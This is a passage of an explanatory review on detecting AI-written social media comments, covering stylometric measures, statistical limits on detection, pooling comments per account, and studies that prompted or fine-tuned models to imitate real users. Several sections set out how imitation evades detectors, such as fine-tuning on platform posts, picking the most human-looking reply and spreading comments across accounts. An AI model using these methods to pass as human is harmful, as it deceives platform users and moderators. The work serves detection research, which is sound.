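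In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) took the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. For each opening, they compared three continuations of similar length: the original, one by a base model, and one by the instruction-tuned version of the same model. One measure was the length of the word sequences that a continuation shares with a large collection of pre-2023 text. In all five kinds of writing, the human originals shared the longest sequences and the instruction-tuned continuations the shortest. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the instruction-tuned continuations and only 9.2% of the base model's.

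A detector can miss base-model text because it was built to recognise chatbots, so the second result does not show that base models write almost like people. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a fairer comparison, in which one detector was trained on text from eight model versions, including the base model. It was right 97.33% of the time on the base model and 100% of the time on versions tuned on preference judgements or for step-by-step reasoning. Tuning still made text easier to detect, but the gap was under three percentage points and came from a handful of texts.

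Xu and Zubiaga (2025) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* that training on human preferences improved the quality of a model's text but also tended to make it longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. So a model's writing can improve by its developer's standards while becoming less like human writing. None of these experiments used comments, but commenters rarely write like a polished assistant, so the gap between human and AI writing may well be wider in comments.

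The argument is much stronger when an operator trains a model to imitate human writing. Fine-tuning a model on a platform's own posts directly aims to reduce the distance between its output and those posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that people had more trouble recognising tweets from a fine-tuned model than from the original one.

Detection can also be hard without any progress in models, because people's writing styles differ. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a group in which 10% of writers are within a distance of 0.05 of the model's style. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts must then flag at least 75% of the texts by those writers, so its average false positive rate across the whole group is at least 7.5%. Garland writes about student essays, but the calculation also applies to people who comment in an assistant's style.

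### What a classifier's accuracy proves

A stylometric classifier uses only its list of measures, so it cannot distinguish two comments that have the same values. In the four-reply example, a classifier that uses only word count scores "this" as 1 and the other three replies as 2. People write two-word replies 60% of the time and the model 90% of the time, so the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the best accuracy from 75% to 65%. A classifier that checks for an exclamation mark keeps the original distance and accuracy, because that feature happens to sort the replies exactly as the ideal detector does. Schnell explains that a cruder score can reduce the separation between the two kinds of writing but cannot increase it.

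Accuracy therefore gives a lower limit on the distance. If a classifier is right with probability *a* on a balanced set, then

$$\text{TV} \ge 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 80% shows that the distance between the two kinds of text is at least 0.6, but an accuracy of 50% shows only that it is at least zero, which is true of any distance. Garland likewise argues that a classifier's failure suggests that two kinds of text are close, but proves it only if the classifier is nearly the best possible. So a neural detector may still succeed where a freshly trained stylometric classifier scores 50%.

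The lower limit applies to the true accuracy, which a test score only estimates. An 80% score on 100 test comments has a standard error of four points. The limit also describes only the two collections in the experiment, so an accidental difference between them, such as the "@" signs mentioned earlier, adds to the distance just as a difference in style does.

### Pooling comments from one account

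The limits so far apply to a single text. In reply to the impossibility argument, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has several texts from the same source. Their example is a Twitter account, which may have hundreds of posts.

The proof uses the fact that, for any distance δ above zero, the model writes some group of texts more often than people do, by exactly δ. The detector counts how many of the account's *n* texts fall into that group and sets its cut-off halfway between the counts expected from a person and from the model. In the four-reply example, the group is the replies with an exclamation mark. Among ten replies, a person would average three of these and the model eight. Calling an account a machine if it has six or more is right about 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a single reply.

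For independent texts, the chance of each kind of error is at most

$$e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

The number of comments needed therefore grows with 1/δ², so halving the distance δ quadruples it. At a distance of 0.2, 150 comments are enough to bring both error rates below 5%, and at 0.1 it takes about 600. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and some differences can be detected with far fewer comments. If a model used some phrase in one comment out of ten and people never used it, the distance could still be as small as 0.1, but 29 comments would be enough to catch the model 95% of the time.

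Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is possible whenever the two kinds of writing are not identical, and the published version, *Position* (2024), keeps that conclusion. The conclusion is consistent with the AUROC bound, which still holds if "text" means the whole set of comments. The distance between the two kinds of writing is larger when measured over sets of comments than over single comments.

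A single stylometric measure shows how quickly pooling can help. Suppose that words of more than six letters make up 10% of the average human comment and 14% of the average machine comment, and that the standard deviation between comments is eight points for both. The class averages then differ by half a standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, the best cut-off is 12%, a quarter of a standard deviation from each average, and a classifier using it is right 60% of the time. Averaging the measure over *n* independent comments leaves the gap unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, so

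$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(0.25\sqrt{n}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. The results are:

| Comments averaged | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.64 | 3% |
| 10 | 79% | 0.87 | 23% |
| 25 | 89% | 0.96 | 57% |
| 50 | 96% | 0.99 | 89% |

A measure that is nearly useless on one comment becomes fairly accurate on 25. But with 25 comments per account, a platform with a 1% limit on false accusations would still miss 43% of the machine accounts (last column).

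Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooling on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with GPT-2 as the generator. When a simple word-count classifier received two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, a second text should raise it only to about 0.81, so something else about the paired data probably also helped the classifier.

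### Why real accounts are harder

The table is calculated as if every comment were drawn independently from all human comments or from all machine comments. But an account usually belongs to one person, and some people always use more long words than others. If a tenth of the variance in the measure comes from such lasting differences between accounts, averaging cannot remove that tenth. Accuracy on 25 comments then falls from 89% to 75%, and it never rises above 79%, however many comments the account has posted. More comments allow a more precise estimate of the account's style, but that style could still belong to either an unusual person or a model. Other measures may help if people and models differ on them by more than people differ among themselves.

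Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent texts by dividing them into independent groups, like the separate topics of a long document, and adding a term for the strength of the dependence. If all of an account's comments form one dependent group, the proof holds only when the dependence is weaker than about half the distance δ between the two kinds of writing. The guarantee therefore fails when that distance is small, which is when it is most needed.

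Many accounts also mix human and machine text. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, calculated the cost for a machine text in which a share α of the sentences could just as well be human, such as "Thank you for your letter". The main term in the amount of text needed grows with

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\delta^2}$$

The same reasoning applies to an account whose owner writes some of the comments. If half are human-written, detection takes four times as many comments, and if 80% are, it takes 25 times as many. In the long-words example, an account that is half human-written would be classified correctly only about 73% of the time from 25 comments, and it would take about 100 to get back to 89%.

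*Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites earlier work on "cyborg" accounts, which behave like bots in some periods and like people in others. It also describes campaigns in which real, verified people post messages that a central organiser has generated with AI. The rest of these people's account history may be entirely human.

Averaging detector scores is a poor way to find a few machine comments among many human ones. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs two detectors on each of a user's tweets and keeps the average, standard deviation, highest and lowest scores, and the share of tweets that score above a threshold. That share can reveal a minority of machine tweets that the average would hide.

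*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) examines a source's texts one at a time. The method starts with a notional stake and uses each text to bet against the hypothesis that the source is human. If that hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so raising the alarm at that point keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% whenever the test stops. One version tests whether all of a source's texts are human, so an alarm can be correct even if only some of them are machine-generated.

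All of these methods need enough text per account. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors over nine months, an average of 2.4 posts per author. It excluded posts of fewer than 50 words because they gave its detector too little text. An operator can make the shortage worse by spreading 50 comments over 50 accounts. Pooling the comments then works only if the platform already knows which accounts belong together.

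## Experiments with models prompted to write posts and replies

In the simplest experiments, researchers prompt a model to write posts or replies, collect real ones from the same platform, and train a classifier to separate the two, which helps show how much human and machine comments differ. The result depends heavily on the prompt. A model asked only for a reply usually writes in an assistant's voice, but one that is also given someone's earlier replies can write more like that person.

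### Replies in the manner of real users

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. It uses 20 replies each from 250 users of X, 492 users of the Reddit forum r/politics, and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote one-sentence replies to the messages those replies had answered, imitating each user. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, had 70 billion.

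Pagan and colleagues measured how human the replies looked by training a detector on equal numbers of generated and human messages and testing it on other messages. They built it from BERT, a small language model from 2018. The prompts contained a persona, a short description of the user's interests and manner that ChatGPT had written from the user's earlier replies. With these prompts, the detector was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, and it was least accurate on X.

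Pagan and colleagues also varied the prompt step by step. Adding a persona to a bare request for a reply left the detector's accuracy about the same or raised it slightly. Adding ten of the user's real replies as examples lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding the user's earlier posts on related matters lowered it by another 2 to 10. Also fine-tuning the model had mixed effects. With the best setup for each model, accuracy was typically about 10 points lower than with the persona alone, and for the least detectable models it was between about 75% and 85%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the headline range as 70–80%.

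Even the lower figures show a wide gap between human and AI replies. An accuracy of 75% on a balanced set implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5, which is a lot for texts of about one sentence. But a detector with 75% accuracy is of little use for judging single comments, because it wrongly flags one human reply in four if its errors fall evenly on both classes.

The design of the experiment may account for part of the gap. Only the models had to answer in one sentence. The human messages in the detector's training data were also a random sample of the users' other messages, so they did not answer the same posts as the generated ones. A neural detector can use differences in length and topic as easily as differences in style.

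The base models (Llama 3.1 in both sizes, Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B) were the hardest to detect. The detector caught the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B more easily, which agrees with the finding by Reinhart and colleagues that instruction tuning makes a model's writing less like people's. Better prompts helped the instruction-tuned models more, which narrowed the difference in detectability.

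Size made no such difference, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama was about as detectable as the small models, or slightly more so. This is evidence against the idea that larger models automatically sound more human, but it is based on a single large model from 2024.

The less detectable replies were also less similar in meaning to the users' own replies. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. When Pagan and colleagues generated many candidate replies and kept the most human-looking one, the detector's accuracy fell further but stayed above 50%.

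### Which features gave the replies away

These accuracy figures come from the neural detector. Pagan and colleagues used stylometry to find out how the generated replies differed from the real ones. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on about twenty measures. These included word count, average word length, punctuation, hashtags, emojis, the type-token ratio and word entropy (which they call a proxy for perplexity). They ranked the measures by how much the random forest relied on each.

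A score for toxicity, meaning hostile or abusive language, ranked high on all three platforms with persona prompts. The other leading measures changed once each model had its best setup:

| Platform | Leading measures with a persona prompt, besides toxicity | Leading measures with the best setup |
|---|---|---|
| X | Hashtags, emojis, word entropy | Average word length, toxicity, share of capital letters |
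| Bluesky | Word count, average word length, word entropy | Average word length, type-token ratio, word count |
| Reddit | Word entropy, word count, average word length | Average word length, word entropy, toxicity |

The change on X occurred because a model given only a persona has no examples of how often a person uses hashtags and emojis, while a model shown ten real replies can copy the habit. Word length is harder to pick up from examples because it depends on hundreds of small word choices. An operator can also correct hashtags by hand, but correcting average word length across thousands of replies would be much harder.

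The ranking is relative, however, so when hashtags stop being informative, the other measures move up even if human and machine replies differ no more on them than before. A high rank also does not show whether the machine replies used longer or shorter words. Several of the measures overlap, since word entropy and the type-token ratio both vary with text length. On Bluesky and Reddit, where word count ranked high, the one-sentence instruction may explain the ranks of all three measures.

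Pagan and colleagues do not report the random forest's own accuracy, so the experiment does not show how well stylometry alone would have done on these replies. The toxicity score also comes from a neural model trained to recognise abuse, not from a count of style features, so a purely stylometric classifier would lack one of the most useful measures on X and Reddit.

A separate vocabulary analysis counted words in 194 categories such as "affection" and "politics". With persona prompts, 15 to 20 categories often differed between machine and human replies on X. With the best setups, only seven did, and only for three of the nine models. Among the last categories that still differed were positive emotion on X and Bluesky and negative emotion on Reddit. The models mostly wrote about the same things as the users but still expressed feelings differently.

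### Counterarguments on Reddit

Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Argues Differently* how well stylometric measures work alone. They studied r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each of 13,498 posts, they took the comments with the most and the fewest upvotes, all written before language models became widespread. GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each wrote one counterargument to each post. The prompt was the post followed by a line telling the model it had one chance to change the writer's view.

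The classifier was a weighted sum of measures, like the one Shan and colleagues used, but with 301 measures instead of 14, including measures of vocabulary, readability, grammar and word emotion. It correctly classified 98.9% of comments it had not seen. A classifier based on 27 scores for argument quality reached 98.1%, though those scores come from neural models. Combining the two sets raised accuracy to 99.3%.

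Machine comments had a type-token ratio 0.20 lower than human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shan and colleagues found the opposite, and length probably explains some of the difference. Dönmez and colleagues let the generators write up to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and did not match the two groups for length. In one of their examples, a 56-word human comment has a ratio of 0.81 and a longer GPT-3.5 comment has a ratio of 0.49. They attribute the lower ratio to repeated words such as "automation", but a longer comment would have a lower ratio in any case.

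The paper's figures also suggest that the machine comments were longer on average. The machine comments scored lower than the human ones on the type-token ratio but slightly higher on Guiraud's measure, which is the type-token ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of words. The two measures therefore rank the groups' vocabulary richness in opposite order. A classifier with 301 measures can learn the difference in length as well as any difference in style, and the 98.9% result does not show how much each contributed.

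The generated comments also resembled one another. The argument scores of two different models' comments on the same post had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.25 for a model's comment and the most upvoted human one. The models matched the original post's style more closely than people did, especially in names and emotional words. A classifier given only the comment cannot use this similarity.

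Accuracy was lower on MAGE, a collection of ten kinds of human and machine text, in which each machine text continues the first 30 words of a human one. Dönmez and colleagues retrained their classifier on MAGE's texts by 27 models. On MAGE's r/ChangeMyView arguments, the classifier was right 87.9% of the time, 11 percentage points less than on their own data. They suggest that the shared opening leads the generating model to write more like the human. The generators and the amount of training text also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

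On all ten kinds of text, the classifier recognised an average of 82.7% of human and machine texts, compared with 93.5% for Longformer, a neural detector. Dönmez and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each model. These classifiers caught 96% of the texts by GPT-J, a base model from 2021, but 57% of those by GPT-3.5-turbo and only 27% of those by its predecessor, text-davinci-003. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of human texts. A more lenient cut-off would have caught more machine texts, but the difference between generators is large. It also conflicts with Pagan and colleagues' data, where base models were harder to catch. Early base models often wrote repetitive or incoherent text, which may have made them easier to catch.

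### Imitating one particular writer

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can imitate a particular person's writing, which is harder than sounding like a person in general. They used emails, news articles, blogs and Reddit posts by 400 ordinary authors. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each received five texts by an author and a summary of a sixth by the same author, and had to write the sixth text. The texts averaged a few hundred words, far longer than typical comments.

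A neural model trained to attribute texts put the right Reddit author among its top five guesses for 90% of the real texts. For GPT-4o's imitations, it put the imitated author there 27% of the time, up from 19% when GPT-4o had seen no examples of the author's writing. The figure was much higher for imitations of news articles (87%), partly because journalists tend to cover distinct topics. Giving the imitating models as many as ten examples instead of two changed little.

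Wang and colleagues also built a stylometric profile of each author from word categories and counts of vocabulary and grammar. Real Reddit texts were closer to their own author's profile than to other authors' profiles 73.8% of the time. On a subset of the texts, imitations by three of the models were closer to the profile of the author they imitated 71.8% of the time. On blogs, the imitations matched the right author 82.7% of the time and the real texts 81.9%.

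On average, the imitations were still further from the author's profile than the author's own texts were. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified all of the real Reddit texts as human but only 10.9% of the imitations. The profile test can match an imitation to its target anyway because it only identifies the person whose writing a text resembles most, even if the text is unlike anything that person would write.

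GPTZero's results also depended on which model wrote the text. With five examples in the prompt, it classified 0.7% of GPT-4o's Reddit texts as human and 20.8% of Gemini's. Wang and colleagues suspect that its makers tuned it to OpenAI's models. When the researchers changed how they chose the examples, GPTZero classified about half of the Reddit imitations as human, but the share that matched the profile of the author being imitated fell from 71.8% to 56.6%.

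### Short messages

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing stylometry on texts as short as real comments. The team collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3n with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 235 billion, then replied in the same place in the thread as each real user. The prompt included a persona and an instruction to write a reply of about the same length as the real one. The generated messages averaged 136 characters, which would be about 25 words of English, and the real ones averaged 156.

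Trokhymovych and colleagues also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the generated text unless the user had used them before. This removed two giveaways that have little to do with style. One artefact remained, as links were far more common in real messages than in generated ones (4.2% against 0.6%).

A stylometric classifier trained on a large set of linguistic measures had an AUROC of 0.858 on users who were not in its training data, compared with 0.969 for the best neural detector. The stylometric classifier's AUROC was 0.909 in English and 0.716 in Chinese.

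As in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, real examples of a person's writing made the imitation harder to detect. For half of the generated messages, the prompt also contained the user's behaviour in five similar threads. With this context, the stylometric classifier's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.817, and the best neural detector's fell from 0.986 to 0.953.

The choice of generator had just as large an effect. The stylometric classifier's AUROC was 0.901 on the small Gemma model and 0.817 on the large Qwen model. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to detect, but Pagan and colleagues did not find this. Gemma and Qwen come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so neither result settles whether size matters.

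Averaging the scores of all of a user's messages raised the stylometric AUROC from 0.858 to 0.960. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, averaging just four messages per user would give about 0.98, and most users probably had more than four. Lasting differences between people's styles would explain why the actual gain was smaller.

Other evidence suggests that word frequencies provide much of the information useful for classifying short replies. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3 8B reply to political posts on X after seeing three of a user's earlier exchanges. Their classifier sorted replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned ones. Using only word frequencies, it recognised the prompted replies with an F1 of 0.78 in English and 0.83 in German. Adding word vectors (numerical codes for meaning) and measures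 of style, grammar, topic and emotion raised the English score to 0.80 and left the German score at 0.83. The prompted replies used more conjunctions than the human ones and were more positive in tone.

These models were also easy to tell apart from one another. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran simulated social networks in which five open-weight models each played many personas. From word patterns alone, a classifier identified the model behind a text 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference, because there were many more personas than models and 33% is 14 times the rate expected from guessing. Still, personas did little to disguise the model, which fits Pagan and colleagues' finding that personas barely affect detection. Roytburg and Ippolito had no human comments for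 comparison.

No study from 2026 appears to have tested short comments by that year's frontier models with a stylometric classifier, though two papers come close. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compares Donald Trump's tweets with imitations by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all older models. On one measure of structural complexity, GPT-4o and Gemini scored significantly lower than the real tweets, while Sonnet did not differ significantly. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with human comments on Reddit. Words about people and relationships made up 6.2% of the agents' comments and 8.7% of the human ones. But the two platforms also differ in topic and audience, so the gap may not come from the models.

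*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) covers newer models but reports no stylometric measures. It reports results for Binoculars, a detector that needs no training because it compares the predictions of two language models. On Reddit posts, its AUROC was 0.967 for GPT-4o, 0.963 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.935 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.896 for GLM-5.2. On the short imitated messages of Trokhymovych and colleagues, a multilingual version scored only 0.665. The texts, prompts and generators all differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to length alone, but a detector that does well on posts may do badly on brief replies.

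## Experiments with models trained on a platform's own posts

A prompt can show a model a few examples of how people write, but the model's underlying tendencies stay the same. Fine-tuning on real posts changes those tendencies directly. Several teams have measured how much closer fine-tuning brings a model's writing to people's and how well detectors can identify the resulting text.

### Small models fine-tuned on tweets

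Kumarage and colleagues ran an early test in 2023. They fine-tuned four small models, three sizes of GPT-2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, on human tweets about vaccines, climate change and Covid-19. They then arranged tweets in groups of 1, 5, 10 or 20, each entirely human or entirely machine-written, and trained several classifiers to tell which was which. One used only style measures. Another was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they retrained as a neural detector. A third combined the two. Their accuracy was as follows:

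| Tweets in a group | Style measures alone | Neural detector alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 91.9% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 92.7% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 98.1% | 99.2% |

On single tweets, the style measures did almost as well as the neural detector, and adding them to it raised accuracy by nearly seven points, so they must have captured something it had missed. The gain shrank with larger groups of tweets, falling to about one point for groups of 20. That could easily be chance, because the experiment had only 250 groups of that size.

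If the ten tweets in each group had been independent, the style measures would have reached about 99% instead of 90.9%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that Kumarage and colleagues took each human group from a single user where they could.

Measures of punctuation and phrasing, such as words per sentence, were the most useful. Lexical richness and readability contributed less. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that these two need longer texts, which is consistent with short comments having few words from which to calculate them.

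Another experiment used stylometry to detect when an account had been hijacked. Each test timeline had 25 tweets, the earlier ones written by people and the rest by a model. The method tracked each style measure from tweet to tweet and chose the point where the most measures shifted suddenly. In 82.2% of cases it found the exact tweet where the author changed, and in 89.2% it came within two tweets. This task is easier in one respect, because the model's style only has to differ from that of the earlier tweets, not from human writing in general.

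The combined detector was slightly less accurate on the larger generators. But all four models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence of how accurate the detector would be if an operator fine-tuned a much more capable one.

### What fine-tuning does to the style measures

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko used newer models in *When Detection Fails*. They started with 11,000 human tweets written before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics such as Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine. For each tweet, they had models write a new one expressing the same opinion on the same topic. They used instruction-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and versions of each that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tweets from 2019.

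The full collection has 505,159 generated posts, but most come in sets of ten, with each set based on one human tweet. The comparisons below use about 7,000 generated posts per generator.

With samples this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Dawkins and colleagues reported an effect size called the rank-biserial correlation. It compares every machine post with every human post on one measure:

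$$R = P(\text{machine higher}) - P(\text{human higher})$$

Suppose one machine post contains three emojis and another contains one, while one human post contains one emoji and another contains none. The machine post has more emojis in three of the four pairs, and the fourth is a tie, so R is 3/4 − 0 = 0.75. A value of +1 means every machine post scores above every human post, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means neither kind tends to score higher. Dawkins and colleagues treat values between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect and values above 0.5 or below −0.5 as large effects.

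A classifier that uses only one measure has an AUROC of (1 + R)/2, where R is that measure's effect size. An R of 0.92 gives an AUROC of 0.96, and an R of 0.05 gives 0.525, which is barely better than guessing.

For GPT-4o, the main results were:

| Measure | R before fine-tuning | R after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
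| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Ratio of capital to small letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.08 | −0.06 |

GPT-4o differed noticeably from people on 20 measures before or after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the size of the difference was below 0.1 on 17 of them. The number of emojis alone would have identified almost every GPT-4o tweet before fine-tuning, but it was useless for this afterwards.

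Hashtags and capital letters are the exceptions. The original GPT-4o tended to use more hashtags than people, and the fine-tuned version used fewer. This may be partly because of how the tweets were collected. Several of the human collections came from searches for particular hashtags, such as #Feminism, so they probably contain more hashtags than usual, while the tweets for fine-tuning were a general sample.

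The reversal would also mislead an old classifier that had learned that many hashtags suggest a machine. That rule would do worse than guessing on the fine-tuned model's output. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, found the same kind of reversal in imitations of literary and blog writing, where features that normally separate human from machine text indicated the wrong source.

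Some of the original differences may come from the software. Dawkins and colleagues noticed that people often leave the apostrophe out of words like "can't", which their program then doesn't count as contractions. The original models' apparent excess of contractions (0.65 for Llama 3 8B) is therefore partly a difference in spelling, which can still help a classifier but doesn't mean that people use fewer contractions.

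Llama 3 8B used more verbs of thinking and feeling than people did, largely because it wrote "Can't believe" so often, whereas people used "believe" in many ways. Both Llama models also used more slang than people, and the larger one tended to write "omg" and "ppl" where people wrote "lol" and "u". These differences shrank after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning moved both models towards the typical human tweet, which did not always mean more varied writing. The original Llama 3 8B had an average type-token ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for people, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.88. But it also cut the model's average tweet from 270 characters to 140, the same as the human ones, and shorter texts have higher ratios anyway. The original GPT-4o already had a ratio of 0.90 in tweets 50% longer than people's, so its vocabulary was probably more varied than theirs at equal length. Fine-tuning cut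 its average tweet to 150 characters and left the ratio almost unchanged at 0.89.

### What detectors could still find

To find out how much of a difference remained, Dawkins and colleagues trained a fresh RoBERTa detector on each generator's own output, with 6,000 machine and 6,000 human tweets. This is a same-generator test. They also ran the commercial detector GPTZero as it was. The fine-tuned results below are for the versions that had seen more tweets in training:

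| Generator | Trained detector, before and after fine-tuning | GPTZero, before and after fine-tuning | Trained detector's recall at a 1% false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% → 83.8% | 82.2% → 49.8% | 99% → 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% → 80.3% | 91.2% → 49.9% | 100% → 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% → 74.1% | 97.1% → 49.9% | 100% → 14% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% → 71.6% | 94.5% → 49.4% | 100% → 13% |

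GPTZero fell to chance on all four fine-tuned models, but the trained detector did not. It was 71.6% accurate on fine-tuned GPT-4o over about 2,400 test tweets, which is far above 50% given a standard error of about one point. That accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43 between the model's tweets and the human ones. Pooling ten independent tweets would raise accuracy to about 96%.

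A platform that limited false accusations to one per 100 human tweets would have caught every tweet by the original GPT-4o but only about one in eight by the fine-tuned version.

These detectors are neural, not stylometric, so 71.6% does not estimate how well style measures would do. On most individual style measures, the difference between AI and human text had shrunk to almost nothing. A stylometric classifier could still combine many small differences, but Dawkins and colleagues did not train one.

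Their figures exclude mentions and links, which they removed from all the tweets because the fine-tuned models produced unrealistic ones and they wanted to test the wording. When they left these in, accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o rose to 79.2%. Part of the detectable difference was therefore in how the tweets used mentions and links.

In a further set of tests, a detector trained on the original GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time on that model but 50.5% of the time on the fine-tuned version. Retraining it on the fine-tuned version's tweets raised accuracy to about 72%. About 21 of the 49 points lost were therefore due to the detector being outdated, and the other 28 to the tweets being harder to tell from human ones.

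Dawkins and colleagues also trained detectors on a closely related generator, because a platform would rarely have the exact one. For fine-tuned GPT-4o, a detector trained on a version fine-tuned on fewer tweets was 69.4% accurate. The loss was larger for some of the Llama models, with accuracy on one version falling from 86.4% to 78.2%. The researchers conclude that detection is not feasible when the exact generator is private. That is fair for single tweets, where even 72% accuracy is too low to act on, but most of the loss happened before the detector's training data changed.

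### Human readers

People did worse than the trained detector. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people online and showed each of them 30 tweets, half of them written by humans. The machine tweets came from the original GPT-4o for 130 participants and from the fine-tuned version for the other 120. Two of the machine tweets were obvious fakes included as attention checks, and the team discarded the answers of the 94 participants who missed either.

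The remaining participants were right 61.2% of the time about the original model and 53.9% about the fine-tuned one. The second figure is only slightly above the 53.6% a participant would have scored by answering "human" every time, since 15 of the 28 tweets, excluding the two checks, were human.

Participants said they expected AI tweets to be formal, neutral and grammatical, with too many emojis and hashtags. These clues helped them recognize tweets from the original GPT-4o but misled them about tweets from the fine-tuned version, much as a classifier trained on outdated data makes mistakes.

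### Adaptation compared with model size

Before fine-tuning, the larger models were no harder to detect than the smaller ones. The trained detector was right 99.0% of the time on the one-billion-parameter Llama and 99.9% on GPT-4o. Fine-tuning even the smallest model on the platform's posts reduced the detector's accuracy by 15 points.

The near-perfect scores could hide some effect of capability, because a detector that is already right 99% of the time has no room to show a further difference. The style measures offer a partial check. The original GPT-4o was much closer to people than the small Llama on the type-token ratio (an R of −0.08 against −0.57) and on contractions (0.39 against 0.69), but its emoji use stood out far more. On these measures, the more capable model was not consistently closer to people.

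After fine-tuning, more capable models were harder to detect, with accuracy falling steadily from 83.8% on the smallest model to 71.6% on GPT-4o. Kumarage and colleagues saw a similar but weaker trend among their fine-tuned models. A plausible explanation is that stronger models are better at learning a style from examples but use it only when trained or prompted to. The evidence is limited because the two GPT models and the two Llama models were also fine-tuned with different procedures.

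Prompting affected detection less than fine-tuning did. When Dawkins and colleagues asked the original GPT-4o to paraphrase a human tweet or write variations on it, the trained detector was still right between 87% and 94% of the time.

### Later experiments

Experiments published in 2026 still use models from 2024 and 2025, and none appears to have fine-tuned a model released in 2026 on social media posts and then tested stylometry on its output. The closest replication is the three-way test on X replies by Münker and colleagues. With the classifier's best set of features, the F1 score for replies from fine-tuned models was 0.64 in English and 0.69 in German, about 0.15 lower than for replies from prompted models.

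With word frequencies alone, the classifier's F1 for fine-tuned replies in English was only 0.50. Adding the other features, which had barely helped with prompted replies, raised it by 14 points, so the remaining traces of AI writing in fine-tuned replies seem to be spread over many weak features. Each language had only 1,000 sets of replies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) measured how training on users' comments changes a model's replies, but they did not test detection. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral, each with about eight billion parameters. In English, Qwen3's replies went from 62% longer than the real ones to 7% shorter, and Ministral's from 43% longer to 2% shorter. The content of the replies improved much less, and in Luxembourgish, for which the models had little training,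 it moved further from what the users had written.

In one example, a real user replied "Story of my life" to a post complaining about a meeting that could have been an email, while the fine-tuned Llama wrote "You should be grateful you have a job." The model's reply has the right length and tone for the platform but the wrong attitude for that person. Style measures applied to one comment would not detect the error.

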